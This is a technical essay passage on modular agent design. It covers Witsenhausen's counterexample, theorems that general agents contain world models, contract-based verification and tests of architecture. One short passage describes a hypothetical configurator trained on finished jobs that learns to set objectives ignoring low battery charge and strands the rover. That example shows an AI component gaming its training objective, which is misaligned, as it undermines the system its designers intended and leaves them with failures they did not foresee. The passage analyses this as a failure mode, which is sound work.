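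Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove exactly when linear control is best. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the starting position and $k^2$ the penalty per squared metre of the first move, with measurement noise of 1. If $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, linear control is always best. At $\sigma = 5$, it is best only if $k$ is at least about 1.98, so the penalty on the first move must be about 100 times that in the rover example. Below the boundary, no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces is exactly optimal, although a simple rule may come very close.

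*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies longer chains of controllers, in which each controller after the first sees only a noisy version of the current state. Every action except the last therefore both changes the state and affects what the next controller can learn.

Modules with separate memories can be in the same position as these controllers, even inside a machine that never restarts. Lu and Li cite an older theorem by Ho and Chu, which shows that linear control is optimal again if each controller has all the information available to the earlier controllers whose actions affect its observations. A shared knowledge base such as Sifakis's could meet this condition, as long as it records the raw information and each module can read it in time.

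### Does anyone have to build the modules?

An agent does not have to separate perception from planning. *Feedback is central to agency* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stores all its raw sensor data and searches over pairs of possible explanations of the data and plans. With 1,000 explanations and 1,000 plans, the car would have to consider a million pairs and repeat much of the work of perception for each plan. On this view, beliefs are a by-product of splitting one large search into two smaller ones. Some adaptive systems may not search at all, such as a tree that regrows lost limbs and shifts its growth towards light.

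Brooks went further and argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that limits this claim. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and follows a deterministic policy for achieving it. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with

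$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If the true probability is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.06 at depth $n = 101$ and 0.02 at depth $n = 1{,}001$. At depth $n = 1{,}001$, the error is at most 0.06 even for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may fail far more often than necessary.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door lets the rover through on 80% of its attempts, and the observer wants to infer this probability from the rover's choices. The observer gives the rover ten attempts and a choice of two goals, which are to get through at most $r$ times or to get through more than $r$ times. The rover's first action commits it to one of them. If the rover is optimal, it picks "more than $r$" when $r$ is 7 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 8. The observer can then conclude, without seeing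 the door, that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. Using more attempts narrows this range.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent sees the state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The inspection rover does not meet the last two conditions because it cannot see the fault or recharge its battery. The bound is also weak for rare events. If crossing the door tips the rover over once in 1,000 attempts, an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ could be wrong about this probability by 0.005, which is five times the true value.

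Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour of varying length. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

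Short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve goals at the next step, are an exception. Their policies need not contain any information about the probabilities. To get through the door on its next move, the rover only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not whether that action works 30% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right in the sense that nobody can train such an agent without its policy coming to encode how the world works, but this doesn't show that the agent has a world-model module or that it plans. A huge lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would pass the same test. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes only that the policy contains a model, and doesn't show how the agent uses it.

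### Replies to the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize their choices, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. An agent that always chose between two options with equal probability could satisfy a looser limit without revealing anything. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough and give an error that shrinks faster, at a rate of about $\log n / n$.

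The extension to hidden states is less informative than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent picks the likelier option on its first move and then acts at random until it has made enough attempts. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the transition probabilities.

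Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states by having the agent bet on future observations. The agent only has to do well on average over a specified set of bets. Suppose the rover bets on whether its next look in room 1 will return "fault". The probability is 0.68 if its readings favour room 1 by one, and 0.76 if they favour it by two. With an even bet, the rover should choose "fault" in both cases, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. If the alternative is a lottery that wins 70% of the time, it should take the lottery in the first case and bet on "fault" in the second. Nayebi proves that bets at many such thresholds recover the probabilities, while even bets alone do not.

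Nayebi also derives what he calls informational modularity. If the bets fall into separate groups, such as bets about leaks and bets about people, an agent with low average regret must remember the distinctions that matter in each group. A single undivided memory of the whole history satisfies this condition, so the theorem does not require a separate module for each group.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly focuses on memory rather than policies. Its agent gets no explicit description of its task or environment and sees only its own trajectory, so anything it knows about its particular environment must be in its memory.

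Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that any suboptimal deterministic agent that considers only the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed limit on $\delta$ below 1 once the goals are deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time. In a 625-state maze, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops.

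The test requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge only of things the tester already knows. The agents in these experiments also planned with an explicit learned model. The results show that the method can find the accurate parts of such a model, but they don't show that an agent without a model would acquire one.

### Correct modules in an incorrect agent

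Even if each module does its own job well, the agent can fail in ways that Demski and Garrabrant would class as problems of subsystem alignment.

Errors in the world model can lead a planner to choose a worse route, even when the errors average out to zero. Suppose the rover has 100 possible routes, each with a true value of 0.70, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.95. If the rover also has a route with a true value of 0.90, which the model estimates perfectly, the planner will choose a worse route about 90% of the time. The planner correctly picks the highest estimate, but a wide search favours routes that the model overestimates. A more powerful planner that searches more routes would make this worse.

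A critic's predictions can stop matching the intrinsic cost even when the hard-wired cost terms stay the same. Suppose the rover's old battery often ran flat in a long corridor, so the critic learned to predict a cost of 1.0 for entering it. A technician then fits a better battery, which reduces the true cost to 0.2. Another route has a cost of 0.5, so the rover keeps taking that one and never collects the experience that would correct the critic.

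A configurator can change another module's objective. If its designers train it to maximise the number of finished jobs, it may learn to set an objective that ignores low charge. The planner then correctly optimises that objective, and the rover finishes more jobs until it gets stranded. The theorem that realistic agents keep their goals does not prevent this, because the configurator selects changes by the number of finished jobs, not by the agent's current utility function.

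Qin and colleagues try to avoid such conflicts by giving all decision-making authority to a single agent. Their installable skill packages have no identity, memory or planner. This prevents two planners from competing for control of the same wheels, but a package can still contain a learned skill whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

### Proving the parts instead of the whole

Formal verification lets engineers combine modules more systematically. They give each module a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If each module's guarantees imply the assumptions of the modules that depend on it, the engineers can prove properties of the whole system without analysing all its code at once.

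| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The corridor is lit and the lens is clean | Estimated positions of obstacles are within 10 cm |
| Planner | Estimated positions are within 10 cm | The path stays 30 cm from every estimated position |
| Motor control | The path has no sharp turns | The rover stays within 5 cm of the path |

If the planner is also guaranteed to avoid sharp turns, these contracts imply that the rover always stays at least $30 - 10 - 5 = 15$ cm from obstacles in a lit corridor. An engineer who replaces the camera only has to recheck the first contract.

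This method relies on every module meeting its contract, and a learned module can rarely guarantee anything without exception. If perception processes ten images a second and meets its guarantee on 99.9% of them, it breaks its contract about once every 100 seconds, and the proof does not cover what happens next. If every breach caused a failure, perception could break its contract on no more than about three images in $10^{13}$ and still meet Sifakis's target of one failure in $10^8$ hours.

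Contracts can also depend on each other circularly. The camera may guarantee accuracy only while the rover drives slowly, and the planner may guarantee slow driving only while the camera is accurate. An engineer can still prove that both conditions hold if the rover starts slowly and each module's guarantee for one step depends only on earlier steps. Without this ordering in time, the two contracts would also be consistent with a fast rover and an inaccurate camera.

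Other limits come from what the contracts leave out. Qin and colleagues' packages declare their inputs, outputs, permissions and dependencies. The runtime can check these declarations without inspecting the code, but a package could pass every check and still tag the wrong pipe. A configurator that changes the planner's cost weights can also invalidate a proof that assumed the old weights, so the contract has to hold for every setting the configurator could choose.

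### Evidence that an architecture realises a model

Behaviour alone cannot show that a modular rover works internally as a POMDP agent. Lu and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes construct a false world model under which an agent's poor performance looks competent. Examining the rover's internals helps, because each row of the table contains a prediction that an engineer can test.

The belief should be a sufficient summary of the past. If two histories should leave the rover with the same belief and the same charge, but it acts differently after them, then either perception is not computing the right belief or the planner is using information other than the belief and the charge.

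The planner should also respond to changes at its interfaces. If an engineer overwrites perception's output so that the probability of room 1 is 0.94 instead of 0.80, the rover should report instead of looking again. If she changes the world model so that the door is jammed, the rover should choose the hatch without further training. Doubling the penalty for each look to 0.10 should make it report after a single reading.

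Richens and colleagues' method provides another check. They show that if the agent is nearly optimal by the standard of its own model, the same questions recover that model, even if it is false. An engineer could compare the recovered model with the world-model module's predictions. If the rover's choices imply that the door opens 80% of the time, but the module predicts 50%, the planner is probably not using the module.

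LeCun's design might pass these tests when it plans but fail them in its fast mode. During planning, a change to the world model should change the system's actions at once. In the fast mode, the same change would have no effect until the system planned again and retrained its fast policy.
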